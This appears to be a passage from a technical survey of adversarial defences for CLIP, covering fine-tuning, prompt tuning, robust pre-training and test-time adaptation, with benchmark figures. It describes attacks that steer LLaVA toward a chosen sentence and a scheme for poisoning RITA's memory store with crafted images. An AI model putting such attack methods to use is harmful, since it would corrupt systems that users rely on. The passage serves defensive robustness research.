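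The optimiser and the length of the training attack matter less than later papers suggest, because changing them mainly improves TeCoA on ImageNet, the dataset it was tuned on. The original TeCoA recipe used two PGD steps for ten epochs, and Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps for two epochs with a different optimiser. Both recipes use 20 attack steps per image in total. The revised recipe raised ImageNet clean accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3% and robust accuracy from 35.8% to 53.2%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* cites this better performance as its reason for adopting the new settings. On the other datasets, robust accuracy stayed at 38.2% and clean accuracy rose by less than three points.

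An unsuitable training recipe can greatly reduce a method's accuracy. When Lu and colleagues tuned on TinyImageNet with ten-step PGD at 2/255, FARE's average clean accuracy dropped from 53.0% to 21.4%, below TeCoA's 36.7%, contradicting the main finding of the paper that introduced FARE. Lu and colleagues used TeCoA's optimiser and schedule for every method, which may not suit FARE.

Model size also has a large effect. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14 with FARE on ImageNet at 4/255, using the same learning rate and ten attack steps for both. Under attacks at 4/255, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 14.8% with ViT-B/32 to 33.3% with ViT-L/14. On the 13 other datasets, robust accuracy rose from 21.9% to 32.4% and clean accuracy from 48.6% to 61.1%. ViT-L/14 also uses smaller image patches, so size alone may not explain the whole difference.

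These effects explain how TeCoA can score 26.5% in one paper and 44.3% in another, even though the second test allows four times the perturbation. The 44.3% is the ImageNet accuracy of a large model that TeCoA tuned on the full ImageNet dataset, using its labels. FARE scores 33.3% on the same test. The fair comparison is on unseen datasets, where TeCoA scores 31.9% and FARE 32.4%. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses these strong encoders as baselines for its training-free method, which makes its comparison more demanding than most.

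### Why so many papers use the weak baselines

The TeCoA paper tuned on ImageNet. The PMG-AFT paper tuned on TinyImageNet instead and retrained TeCoA on it for comparison, and later researchers followed. Fu and colleagues state that they use PMG-AFT's settings, and Lu and colleagues take the settings for their main comparison from the TGA-ZSR paper, which did not tune on ImageNet. Retraining every rival method also takes less compute on a small dataset.

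A fair test of two defences should use the same underlying model. The main encoders from Schlarmann et al. are ViT-L/14, while most later work uses ViT-B/32 or ViT-B/16. Xing et al. therefore had to train their own baselines to match their model, and they describe the fine-tuned encoders only as a reference. But matching the model does not require training on the same small dataset. Schlarmann et al. and Lu et al. both tuned ViT-B/32 on full ImageNet.

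The weak baselines also appear outside the papers they were trained for. In the comparison by Xing and colleagues, the averages for TeCoA, FARE and undefended CLIP over nine of the datasets (Caltech101, pets, flowers, aircraft, cars, scenes, food, satellite images and textures) match the figures in Fu and Zhang's survey to the first decimal. The survey's conclusion that training-free methods beat fine-tuning therefore appears to rest on encoders tuned on TinyImageNet.

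Stronger training removes most of TTC's advantage over fine-tuned encoders. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TTC averaged 39.2% robust and 59.8% clean accuracy, far ahead of their fine-tuned encoders. FARE, tuned on ImageNet with the same ViT-B/32 model, averaged 38.0% robust and 60.5% clean accuracy on the 13 datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used. The two sets of datasets overlap only in part, so these figures don't show which method is better. But the attack on FARE targeted the complete defence, while the attack on TTC targeted only the underlying model, without TTC.

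## Learning robust prompts and training robust models from scratch

Adversarial fine-tuning adjusts tens of millions of weights using about a million images or fewer. Adversarial prompt tuning freezes both encoders and learns only a few vectors that replace the words around a class name. Adversarial pre-training trains the image encoder from scratch on billions of attacked images. How well a learned prompt works depends largely on how far an attack can move the image's embedding, which pre-training can change but a text prompt cannot.

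### APT: learning the words around a class name

CLIP's text encoder first turns each word of a prompt into a vector, which has 512 numbers in the smaller CLIP models. Prompt tuning replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with adjustable ones that need not match any real word. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, learned such vectors from attacked images. Their method, Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), puts M learned vectors v in front of each class name and solves

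minimise over v: the sum over all training images of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; v) ]

This is the adversarial fine-tuning formula with the prompt in place of the encoder's weights. The training step is also the same, using three-step PGD against the current prompt, except that the gradient flows back through the frozen text encoder to v.

When all classes share 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, APT trains 8,192 numbers. The image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 has about 88 million weights, nearly 11,000 times as many. APT can also learn separate vectors for each class, which requires training 8.2 million numbers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

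The next table gives averages over 11 datasets, with training and testing both at 4/255. Li and colleagues trained a new prompt on labelled images from each dataset.

| Classifier | Training images per class | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | none | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| APT, shared vectors | 1 | 33.1 | 11.4 |
| APT, shared vectors | 16 | 51.1 | 20.2 |
| APT, shared vectors | all | 54.9 | 24.8 |
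| APT, vectors for each class | all | 59.4 | 27.0 |
| Linear classifier, no text | all | 54.9 | 27.5 |

("All" means 100 per class for ImageNet.)

Part of the gain comes from fitting the prompt to the dataset. With 16 images per class, APT's prompts were on average 6.9 points more robust than prompts tuned on clean images, but 3.8 points less accurate on clean images. The total gain in robustness over hand-written prompts was 9.9 points, so about three points of it did not require attacked images. The last row of the table shows a model whose text encoder is replaced with a linear layer trained on attacked images. It is just as robust, but it can't classify anything outside its training classes.

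A shared prompt can handle new classes, but little of its benefit transfers to other datasets. When Li and colleagues tuned one vector on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets, robust accuracy rose from 10.4% to 12.1% and clean accuracy from 31.4% to 32.5%. In *TAPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite this dependence on the training distribution and the need for labelled data as reasons to tune prompts during inference instead.

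All these results use an image encoder that TeCoA had already made robust. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, APT either did no better than hand-written prompts or collapsed during training. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trainable parameters. Another possible reason is that the text prompt sets the class vectors but doesn't affect where the attacked image's embedding lands. Attacks move undefended CLIP's image embeddings so far that an attacker who knows the class vectors can probably reach a wrong one wherever the prompt puts them.

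### AdvPT, and the attacker who learns the prompt

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, had proposed a cheaper method, AdvPT, which attacks each training image only once:

1. Ten-step PGD at 8/255 pushes the image's embedding away from its original position, without using any text.
2. The trainer stores the resulting embeddings e′ in a bank and sets the image encoder aside.
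3. The trainer tunes 32 prompt vectors so that the stored embeddings match the correct class texts:

minimise over v: the sum over the bank of −log [ exp(cos(e′, t_y(v)) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(e′, tₖ(v)) / τ) ]

For ViT-B/16, the 32 vectors contain 16,384 numbers. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights of both encoders but does not know that a learned prompt has replaced the usual one. They tested AdvPT with 40-step PGD at 16/255, which again pushed embeddings away from their original positions. AdvPT averaged 37.0% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 13.6% for undefended CLIP. The attack was weak, since other attacks reduce undefended CLIP to about 3% at 1/255. AutoAttack, which targets the match between image and text, reduced undefended CLIP to 0.0%, while AdvPT kept between 3.3% and 29.5%, depending on the dataset and model.

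An attacker who obtains the learned prompt only has to use its text embeddings in the attack's loss. The image encoder is still the public one, so its gradients are as useful as before. Li and colleagues measured how much knowing the prompt helps an attacker against APT. With vectors shared across classes, robust accuracy was 24.8% when the attacker used the learned prompt and at least 35.3% with any of six other prompts. With separate vectors for each class, the figures were 27.0% and at least 42.0%.

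AdvPT would probably lose more of its protection than APT against an attacker who has the learned prompt. Li and colleagues also trained a version of APT on attacks against a fixed hand-written prompt, so that, as in AdvPT, the attacks never adapted to the prompt being learned. Even with a TeCoA encoder, this version reached only 12.3% robust accuracy against such an attacker, two points above a hand-written prompt. AdvPT uses the ordinary encoder, with which APT failed altogether, so it would probably keep little of its protection.

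*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) found a similar weakness in image classifiers that use learned prompts but no text. It reports that standard adversarial training of the prompts gave 66.6% accuracy against attacks transferred from other models, but 5.1% against an attack that only queried the defended model. The paper attributes this difference to training with gradients from the frozen, undefended network, which made the prompts resistant only to attacks that rely on such gradients.

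A defender could keep the prompt secret and replace it often, since retraining takes little compute, but an attacker with similar images could train a similar prompt. In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who also developed AdvPT, call their earlier threat model restricted and give the attacker the learned prompt. They also conclude that prompts alone have too little capacity to repair damaged embeddings, so NAP-Tuning adds small two-layer networks that learn to correct the representations inside the frozen model.

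Making a text prompt longer improves robustness only a little. Li and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 16.8% to 20.2% by going from one shared vector to 16, but half of that gain came from the first three extra vectors. *MoAPT* (2025) achieved larger gains by learning several prompts. Two prompts of 16 vectors were on average 3.9 points more robust than one prompt of 32, and four were 4.3 points more robust than one of 64.

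### Prompts that correct each other

Learned vectors can also go into the image encoder, alongside the image patches. These visual prompts, unlike text prompts, change the image's embedding. FAP, which learns prompts for both encoders, can therefore gain some robustness even when it starts from a non-robust encoder, but it uses the same prompts for every image.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, generate new prompts for each image. Their method, released in May 2026, works in four steps:

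1. The text encoder embeds "a photo of a {class}" for every class. These embeddings serve as a fixed starting point, the semantic anchor.
2. A small network turns the anchor into visual prompts, and the image encoder processes the image together with them.
3. Another small network turns the image's embedding into a shift of the text prompt, and the text encoder embeds the classes again.
4. The new text embeddings go back to step 2 to produce updated visual prompts, and the model compares the resulting image embedding with the texts.

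The model does this for 32 randomly altered copies of the image and gives more weight to copies whose embeddings agree. Liu and colleagues train both networks on images attacked with two-step PGD at 1/255. No parameters change at inference, so this is a training-time defence, although it needs extra computation for every image.

With 16 training images per class, closed-loop prompting averaged 72.7% clean accuracy and 65.1% robust accuracy over 11 datasets, under 100-step PGD at 1/255. FAP, the best rival, averaged 65.3% clean and 34.6% robust. With one image per class, closed-loop prompting had 41.1% robust accuracy, while the rivals averaged about 2.4%. On classes left out of training, its robust accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 21.9% for FAP.

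The loop contributes little to these results. Removing it while keeping both networks and the anchor lowered accuracy by less than one point on each of the two datasets tested. On the texture dataset DTD, feeding the updated text back to the image encoder moved the image's embedding by only about two millionths of its length. The useful correction after the first pass therefore runs from image to text, and it raised accuracy on DTD from 38.5% to 54.5%. On Caltech101, a version without the anchor or either network already reached 84.5% robust accuracy, compared with 67.3% for FAP and 92.0% for the full method. Most of the lead over FAP on that dataset probably comes from combining 32 copies or from the training loss.

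The main results also depend on a single run of the attack. When Liu and colleagues restarted PGD eight times, robust accuracy fell from 85.2% to 54.9% on a dataset of pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD. Drops this large suggest that the random copies make each run's gradients unreliable. After eight restarts, the method beats FAP's single-run score on DTD by 6.5 points instead of 26.

Liu and colleagues also trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets, reporting 52.8% average robust accuracy at 1/255 compared with 20.9% for TeCoA. They say the baselines were trained on ImageNet too. But their TeCoA and FARE figures match those in Fu and Zhang's survey to the first decimal, and the survey's figures appear to come from the weak encoders tuned on TinyImageNet.

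### Pre-training on attacked images

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a robust image encoder from scratch instead of repairing an existing one. Their model, ΔCLIP, learned from DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion image-text pairs from the web. The training objective is CLIP's own, with attacked images in place of clean ones. Unlike TeCoA's loss, it compares each image with the captions in its batch instead of a fixed list of class names, so the wrong answers that the attacker can aim for are different at every step. The text encoder had already been through ordinary training on clean data and stayed frozen. Wang and colleagues mixed the original captions with machine-written ones in equal parts and added a loss for generating captions. They trained in three stages:

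| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Counting repeats, that is about 5.8 billion images. FARE's two passes through ImageNet come to about 2.6 million, less than a two-thousandth as many.

The next table compares the resulting encoders under two Auto-PGD attacks at 4/255, run on 1,000 images from each dataset. The right-hand columns show averages over Caltech101, cars, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, textures, satellite images, aircraft, flowers and pets.

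| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Nine other datasets, clean | Nine other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 76.6 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, tuned at 4/255 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 23.3 |
| FARE, tuned at 4/255 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 56.6 | 23.8 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 56.3 |

ΔCLIP is almost as accurate on clean images as undefended CLIP, and its robust accuracy on the nine other datasets is more than twice that of the fine-tuned encoders.

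### Why broad training data should help

Adversarial training makes an encoder stable around the images it has seen, but a single dataset gives it little from which to generalise that stability to very different images. Labels narrow the training further. TeCoA's loss uses only ImageNet's class names, which include just a few broad kinds of car. Web captions name car makes, species and places, so an encoder trained to match them under attack must preserve much finer distinctions.

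FARE uses no labels, yet its accuracy at identifying car models falls from 63.8% to 12.7% under attack, so labels can't be the whole explanation. ΔCLIP's accuracy falls only from 91.7% to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned encoders overfit to ImageNet because its images lack diversity.

Their results fit this explanation. Robust accuracy drops by 19 points for TeCoA and 12 for FARE from ImageNet to the other nine datasets, but by less than four for ΔCLIP. Undefended CLIP's clean accuracy drops by about the same amount as ΔCLIP's robust accuracy, so ΔCLIP's robustness transfers roughly as well as ordinary recognition does. The exception is EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where ΔCLIP's robust accuracy is 5.0% and FARE's is 11.1%. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT is also low (37.8%, compared with 61.4% for CLIP), perhaps because its training data contained few satellite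 images.

But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. ΔCLIP uses ViT-H/14, which has about twice as many weights as the ViT-L/14 encoders it is compared with, and it takes larger images than the fine-tuned models. Its last training stage also used a stronger attack. Size alone is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 30 points, since moving FARE from ViT-B/32 to the much larger ViT-L/14 added about ten. Measuring how much the broad data contributes would require training a ViT-L/14 in the same way. The nine datasets are also closer to ΔCLIP's adversarial training data than to that of the fine-tuned encoders, because a billion web images include many cars, flowers and pets.

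### Adding a robust chat model

The "double" in the paper's title refers to a further round of adversarial training for LLaVA, a chat model that feeds the output of a CLIP image encoder into a language model, so Fu and Zhang list the whole defence under the name LLaVA. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches LLaVA to predict the next word of a correct answer about an image. In the adversarial version, PGD changes the image to make the correct words less likely, and LLaVA is then trained to predict those words from the changed image.

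The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. The attacks covered 500 random samples.

| Image encoder | Adversarial instruction tuning | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| FARE | none | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | none | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 3 steps at 4/255 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 5 steps at 8/255 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

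Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Replacing FARE with ΔCLIP nearly doubles accuracy under attack. Instruction tuning at 8/255 adds 1.4 points against the weaker attack and 11.3 against the stronger one, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.3 points.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the chat models output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With a budget of 16/255, 65.0% of attacks succeeded against the model with FARE and 3.3% against the one with ΔCLIP and tuning at 8/255. They ran only 60 attacks per model, and an attack counted as failed even if the model ignored the image and wrote something irrelevant.

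Adversarial instruction tuning did not work with the ordinary CLIP encoder, which left the chat model completely unusable.

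## Adapting prompts to each test image

A prompt learned before deployment stays the same for every image, attacked or not. Test-time prompt tuning learns a new prompt for each image, without a label and with both encoders frozen. Researchers first used it to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and that version gives almost no protection against attacks. Versions built for defence are far more robust, but in experiments that separate the effect of tuning from the effect of combining many altered copies of the image, most of the robustness comes from combining the copies and the tuning adds little.

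### Ordinary test-time prompt tuning

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the basic method, TPT. It relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For each image, TPT takes five steps:

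1. It makes 63 random crops of the image and adds the original, which gives 64 views.
2. CLIP computes class probabilities for every view.
3. TPT keeps the 10% of views with the lowest entropy and averages their probabilities. A crop that misses the object usually gives an uncertain prediction, so this step is meant to remove such crops.
4. One gradient step adjusts the four prompt vectors that start out as "a photo of a", so that the entropy of the average falls.
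5. CLIP classifies the image with the new prompt. The prompt then returns to its starting value before the next image.

With CLIP ViT-B/16, TPT raised average accuracy on four variants of ImageNet, such as sketches and artistic renditions, from 57.2% to 60.8%.

TPT does not stop attacks. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the same CLIP model with 100-step PGD at 4/255, and TPT's accuracy was 0.0% on each of seven datasets. TPT's new text prompt, like APT's, cannot change the attacked image's embedding.

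### Splitting the entropy in two

R-TPT, the defence that Sheng and colleagues built on TPT, starts from an identity. Let p_b be the prediction for view b, B the number of selected views and p̄ their average. Since p̄(c) is the average of the p_b(c), it can be expanded once inside the entropy formula:

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c) = −(1/B) Σ_b Σ_c p_b(c) log p̄(c)

Next, −log p̄(c) equals −log p_b(c) + log [p_b(c) / p̄(c)]. Substituting this gives

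H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ_b H(p_b) + (1/B) Σ_b KL(p_b ‖ p̄)

The entropy of the average prediction is therefore the average entropy of the views plus their average divergence from that prediction. Suppose one view gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 using natural logarithms. Each view has an entropy of 0.325 and diverges from the average prediction by 0.368. These add up to 0.693, so disagreement between the views accounts for more than half of the loss in this example.

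On a clean image, CLIP's predictions for the confident views mostly agree, so the divergence term is small. An attacker fits the perturbation to the pixels of the original image, and cropping or flipping disturbs that fit. CLIP then classifies some views correctly but still misclassifies others. The original attacked image can also pass the entropy filter, because CLIP's prediction for it is often very confident.

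If we add a third view to the example, a corrupted one that also predicts (0.1, 0.9), the average becomes (0.37, 0.63) and the loss is 0.657. The loss would fall to 0.325 if the one correct view switched to "dog", and it would fall just as far if both corrupted views switched to "cat". But gradient descent moves the predictions towards "dog", because that class already has the higher average probability, so forcing the views to agree can make the only correct prediction wrong.

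With more than two classes, the effect is less predictable. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, proved that lowering the entropy of the average can push a view that disagrees with the average further towards its own class. Suppose the average ranks dog first, cat second and car third, and one view is split between cat and car. The gradient then raises the probability of "cat" in that view, because the average ranks cat above car. The risk R-TPT attributes to the divergence term is real, but the term does not always produce agreement.

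### R-TPT: separate entropies and weighted views

R-TPT drops the divergence term and minimises only the average entropy of the selected views:

L_R-TPT = (1/B) Σ_b H(p_b)

A view's prediction no longer has to move towards the mean. The most confident views also have little influence on the update. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the absolute slope of the entropy with respect to the difference between their scores is p(1 − p) · |log(p / (1 − p))|. This is 0.198 at p = 0.9 but 0.007 at p = 0.999, nearly 30 times smaller. An attacked image that CLIP misclassifies with near certainty therefore barely affects the prompt.

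R-TPT then combines the predictions of all the views, including those the entropy filter left out. It weights each view by its reliability, which is the average cosine similarity between the view's embedding and those of its nearest neighbours among the other views. In examples Sheng and colleagues plotted, the original attacked image was an outlier and got a weight close to zero.

The next table gives averages over seven datasets for ViT-B/16 under the 100-step attack at 4/255. It leaves out an eighth dataset, of aircraft, because those images were evidently not attacked. For each method, including undefended CLIP, clean and robust accuracy on them are identical.

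| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| TPT | 67.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain average over all views | 63.4 | 35.2 |
| R-TPT | 66.4 | 43.7 |

A plain average provides most of the protection without any tuning. Sheng and colleagues tested the components separately in another experiment, using a ResNet-50 version of CLIP at 1/255. The average scores from this experiment include the aircraft images, which again were evidently not attacked. Including them raises the robust scores of undefended CLIP and prompt tuning alone by about two points, and lowers those of the plain average and the full method by about four.

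| Components | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| Prompt tuning only | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain average only | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Weighted average only | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain average and prompt tuning | 53.3 | 44.3 |
| Weighted average and prompt tuning | 53.7 | 45.8 |

Once the views are weighted, prompt tuning adds 1.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.1 points of clean accuracy. The experiment does not show whether dropping the divergence term helps, because prompt tuning alone scores the same as TPT and no row combines weighted views with TPT's original loss.

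Later work supports the view that tuning the prompt matters little. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared R-TPT with ZERO, which takes a vote among the low-entropy views and changes no parameters. With ViT-B/16 at 4/255, average robust accuracy over 11 datasets was 37.6% for R-TPT and 37.7% for ZERO. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found the same pattern on unattacked images from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for standard classifiers. Choosing views by entropy raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points, while the gradient step lowered it by 0.03.

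The R-TPT paper also includes a rare comparison of different kinds of defence on what were evidently the same perturbations, computed against plain CLIP ViT-B/32 at 4/255. With aircraft again excluded, FARE averaged 44.7% robust accuracy, R-TPT 39.1% and TeCoA 35.9%. R-TPT kept far more clean accuracy, at 62.5%, than FARE (46.9%) or TeCoA (37.3%).

An attack computed against TeCoA's own weights reduced its accuracy to 14.0%. Adding R-TPT raised this only to 23.9%, compared with the 39.1% that R-TPT reached on plain CLIP. Sheng and colleagues attribute the gap to TeCoA's lower clean accuracy and to the harder adversarial images that attacks on a robust encoder produce. R-TPT's results on plain CLIP may therefore depend partly on how easily cropping disrupts perturbations made for a fragile model.

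### TAPT: prompts for both encoders

TAPT tunes prompts in the image encoder as well as the text encoder, so its update can move the image's embedding. Like TPT, it makes 64 views of the image, keeps the most confident 10% and takes one gradient step. It also keeps TPT's objective, the entropy of the average prediction over those views, which includes the divergence term that R-TPT removes.

Its main addition is a comparison with ImageNet. At each layer of the image encoder, TAPT computes the mean and variance of the selected views' embeddings. It compares them with two sets of reference values stored in advance, one for clean and one for adversarial conditions. Wang and colleagues computed the clean set with normally tuned prompts and the adversarial set with prompts tuned on attacked images. The full loss is

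L_TAPT = H(p̄) + α · D_adv + (1 − α) · D_clean

Each D adds up the absolute differences from one set of reference values, averaged over the layers. The main experiments use α = 0.5, which gives the two distances equal weight. If a value lies between its clean and adversarial references, moving it towards either one then leaves the sum of the distances unchanged. The alignment terms therefore pull values outside that range back towards it but do not favour any point within it.

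TAPT needs no labels at inference, but it depends on earlier training. Its initial prompts come from adversarial prompt tuning on labelled ImageNet images attacked with two-step PGD, and its reference values also come from ImageNet.

Tuning these starting prompts for each test image greatly improves robustness. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TAPT with separate prompts for the two encoders averaged 53.8% accuracy over ImageNet and ten other datasets with ViT-B/16, 36.6 points more than the same prompts without per-image tuning. With ViT-B/32, it averaged 49.0%, a gain of 38.0 points.

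However, AutoAttack was no harder than PGD for the adapted model. On Caltech101 with ViT-B/16, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy with fixed prompts from 65.3% to 57.1%, while TAPT's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.3%. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker computes the perturbation before inference, when the prompt for that image does not yet exist. An attack that is stronger against the fixed model may therefore not be stronger against TAPT.

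### RITA: matching sets of views and descriptions

In *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of embeddings instead of single predictions. Their method, RITA, represents the image by the embeddings of 64 views and each class by the embeddings of several prompts, four by default. Like COLA, it then uses optimal transport to match the two sets with the smallest total distance. The distance between a view and a prompt is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

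Suppose two views have these costs for two descriptions of a cat (the numbers are invented):

| | Description 1 | Description 2 |
|---|---|---|
| View A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| View B | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Pairing A with the first description and B with the second gives the smallest average distance, 0.71. Averaging all four pairs would give 0.75. The matching lets a view of a cat's face match one description and a view of its tail another. RITA repeats the calculation for every class, with an extra term that makes the matching slightly less strict, and picks the class with the smallest distance. Every view has the same weight, so the matching can't discard a corrupted view, but no view counts for more than 1/64 of the total.

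RITA also stores reliable views from earlier images. If a view's entropy is below a threshold, RITA stores its embedding under the view's predicted class. When a class's store is full, a new view replaces the stored view with the highest entropy if the new view's entropy is lower. RITA rotates the stored embeddings towards their class's text embedding, matches the new image's views with them and adds the cost of this matching to the first cost. Zhu and colleagues describe one prompt update per image, but their published algorithm doesn't include it.

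They report these averages over eight datasets, with PGD at 1/255:

| Method | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, robust | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over views | 57.8 | 48.3 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| R-TPT | 57.1 | 47.9 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| RITA | 58.6 | 49.7 | 62.0 | 52.7 |

RITA has the highest robust accuracy, but it beats a plain average by only 1.1 to 1.4 points. The plain average also slightly beats R-TPT in this comparison, although it was 8.5 points behind in R-TPT's own ViT-B/16 test. RITA uses class descriptions written by a language model, which could explain some of its lead over R-TPT. Zhu and colleagues also changed settings for particular datasets. For example, they switched off the descriptions for satellite images with ViT-B/16.

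RITA improves accuracy on clean images less than its paper suggests. The paper lists 53.2% clean accuracy for undefended ViT-B/16, but its figures for all eight datasets match those that Sheng and colleagues reported for ResNet-50. They reported 61.4% for ViT-B/16, so RITA's improvement is probably less than one percentage point.

The benefit of the store is also uncertain. In a test of RITA's components on ViT-B/32, adding the store raised robust accuracy on the eight datasets from 49.4% to 55.0%. But the complete method scored only 49.7% in the main results with the same model and budget, which would make the gain 0.3 points. A small gain is more plausible, since the store added 0.4 points on ImageNet.

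### What carries over from one image to the next

The four methods differ in what they tune and what they keep.

| Method | Tuned for each image | Starting point | Kept between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | Text prompt | "a photo of a" | Nothing learned from test images |
| R-TPT | Text prompt | "a photo of a" | Nothing learned from test images |
| TAPT | Image and text prompts | Prompts tuned on ImageNet | Fixed ImageNet statistics |
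| RITA | Text prompts | "a photo of a" | A changing store of view embeddings |

Resetting the prompt is essential for TAPT. When Wang and colleagues reset it after every image, robust accuracy averaged 47.9% on the ten datasets other than ImageNet. Resetting after every 32 images lowered this to 44.5%, although accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 49.9% to 51.6%. Without resets, accuracy fell to 3.8% on the ten datasets and 0.5% on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues recommend resetting after every image because an attacker could otherwise poison the prompt through earlier inputs.

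RITA's store has a similar weakness. An attacker could submit cat pictures that CLIP confidently classifies as dogs. Views of these pictures that CLIP still confidently misclassifies would pass the entropy test, enter the dog store and replace less confident pictures of real dogs. Later cat pictures, even unaltered ones, would then match the dog class better than they should. The replacement rule makes this worse because it keeps the most confident mistakes longest.

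In RITA's robustness tests, the store presumably filled up with views of attacked images, and this did not lower overall accuracy. But those attacks targeted one image at a time and were not designed to corrupt the store. Zhu and colleagues state that each test image is processed without access to the others, which contradicts their description of the store.

*The Illusion of Progress?* used ResNet-50 to test the danger on eight other methods that learn from a stream of images. When Sheng and colleagues mixed attacked images into the stream, five of the methods each lost 1.4 to 1.9 points of accuracy on average. One method that keeps earlier features in memory fell from 35.8% to 14.8% on satellite images. It lost only 0.2 points on average when it used many augmented views of each image, so RITA's views may offer some protection. But another method with augmented views lost 1.4 points, and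 none of these attacks was designed to poison a memory.

### When tuning makes a wrong answer more confident

Entropy does not depend on which class is correct. The predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, so an update can lower the loss by making the model more confident in either class. If the selected views mostly favour the wrong class, minimising the entropy of their average tends to increase the model's confidence in that class. R-TPT's loss has a related weakness, since it increases confidence in whichever class each view already favours.

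Selecting confident views doesn't reliably prevent this. Sukumar and Thayasiyam examined clean images on which the averaged prediction was wrong even though at least one view was right. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors. On these images, ranking views by entropy put a correct view ahead of an incorrect one only 50.3% of the time with a vision transformer, no better than chance. Selecting views by entropy gave the right answer on 20.2% of these images, compared with 17.2% for random selection and 84.0% for selection using the true labels.

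Embedding-based measures did no better. A score for how central a view's embedding was among the others ranked correct views first only 45.4% of the time. R-TPT's reliability weights may have the same problem, since they also favour typical views. They can remove a single attacked original, but if many views share the same corruption, those views will be close neighbours and receive high weights.

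The extra confidence raises calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, this error on ten clean datasets was 5.7% for CLIP and 11.3% after either TPT or R-TPT. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) also warns that prompts tuned only on unlabelled test data can produce confident errors. The problem can grow when updates accumulate over many images. *CAMA* (2026) describes how entropy minimisation reinforces an existing bias until the predictions collapse, and proposes an objective that also rewards variety across a batch of images.

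*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to correct overconfidence on single images. If tuning has lowered a prediction's entropy, the method divides the scores by the smallest temperature that restores the entropy CLIP had before tuning. This removes the added confidence but doesn't change the order of the classes, so it can't fix a wrong prediction. It also helps little when an attack has already made CLIP overconfident, because the entropy was too low before tuning began.

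## Correcting the image before it is classified

R-TPT gains little from its new prompt, so a defender can leave CLIP's weights and prompts unchanged and correct the pixels instead. The best-known method that does this, test-time counterattack, changes an attacked image so that its embedding moves away from where it started. This restores many correct answers, but moving away doesn't reliably lead to the correct class, and later methods mostly try to search more widely or give the image a target to move towards. Nearly all the robust accuracies in this section come from attacks computed against the encoder alone, without the correction.

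### Three ideas from ordinary classifiers

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe adapted three earlier defences to CLIP as rivals for their own.

Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) classifies several flipped and cropped views of the image and combines the results. Xing and colleagues used nine views. TTE relies on the same effect as R-TPT's altered copies.

Anti-adversary adds a perturbation to the image that makes the classifier more confident. In the CLIP version, two steps raise the cosine similarity between the image and whichever class text is already closest. After a successful attack, the closest text belongs to a wrong class, so the correction tends to reinforce the error.

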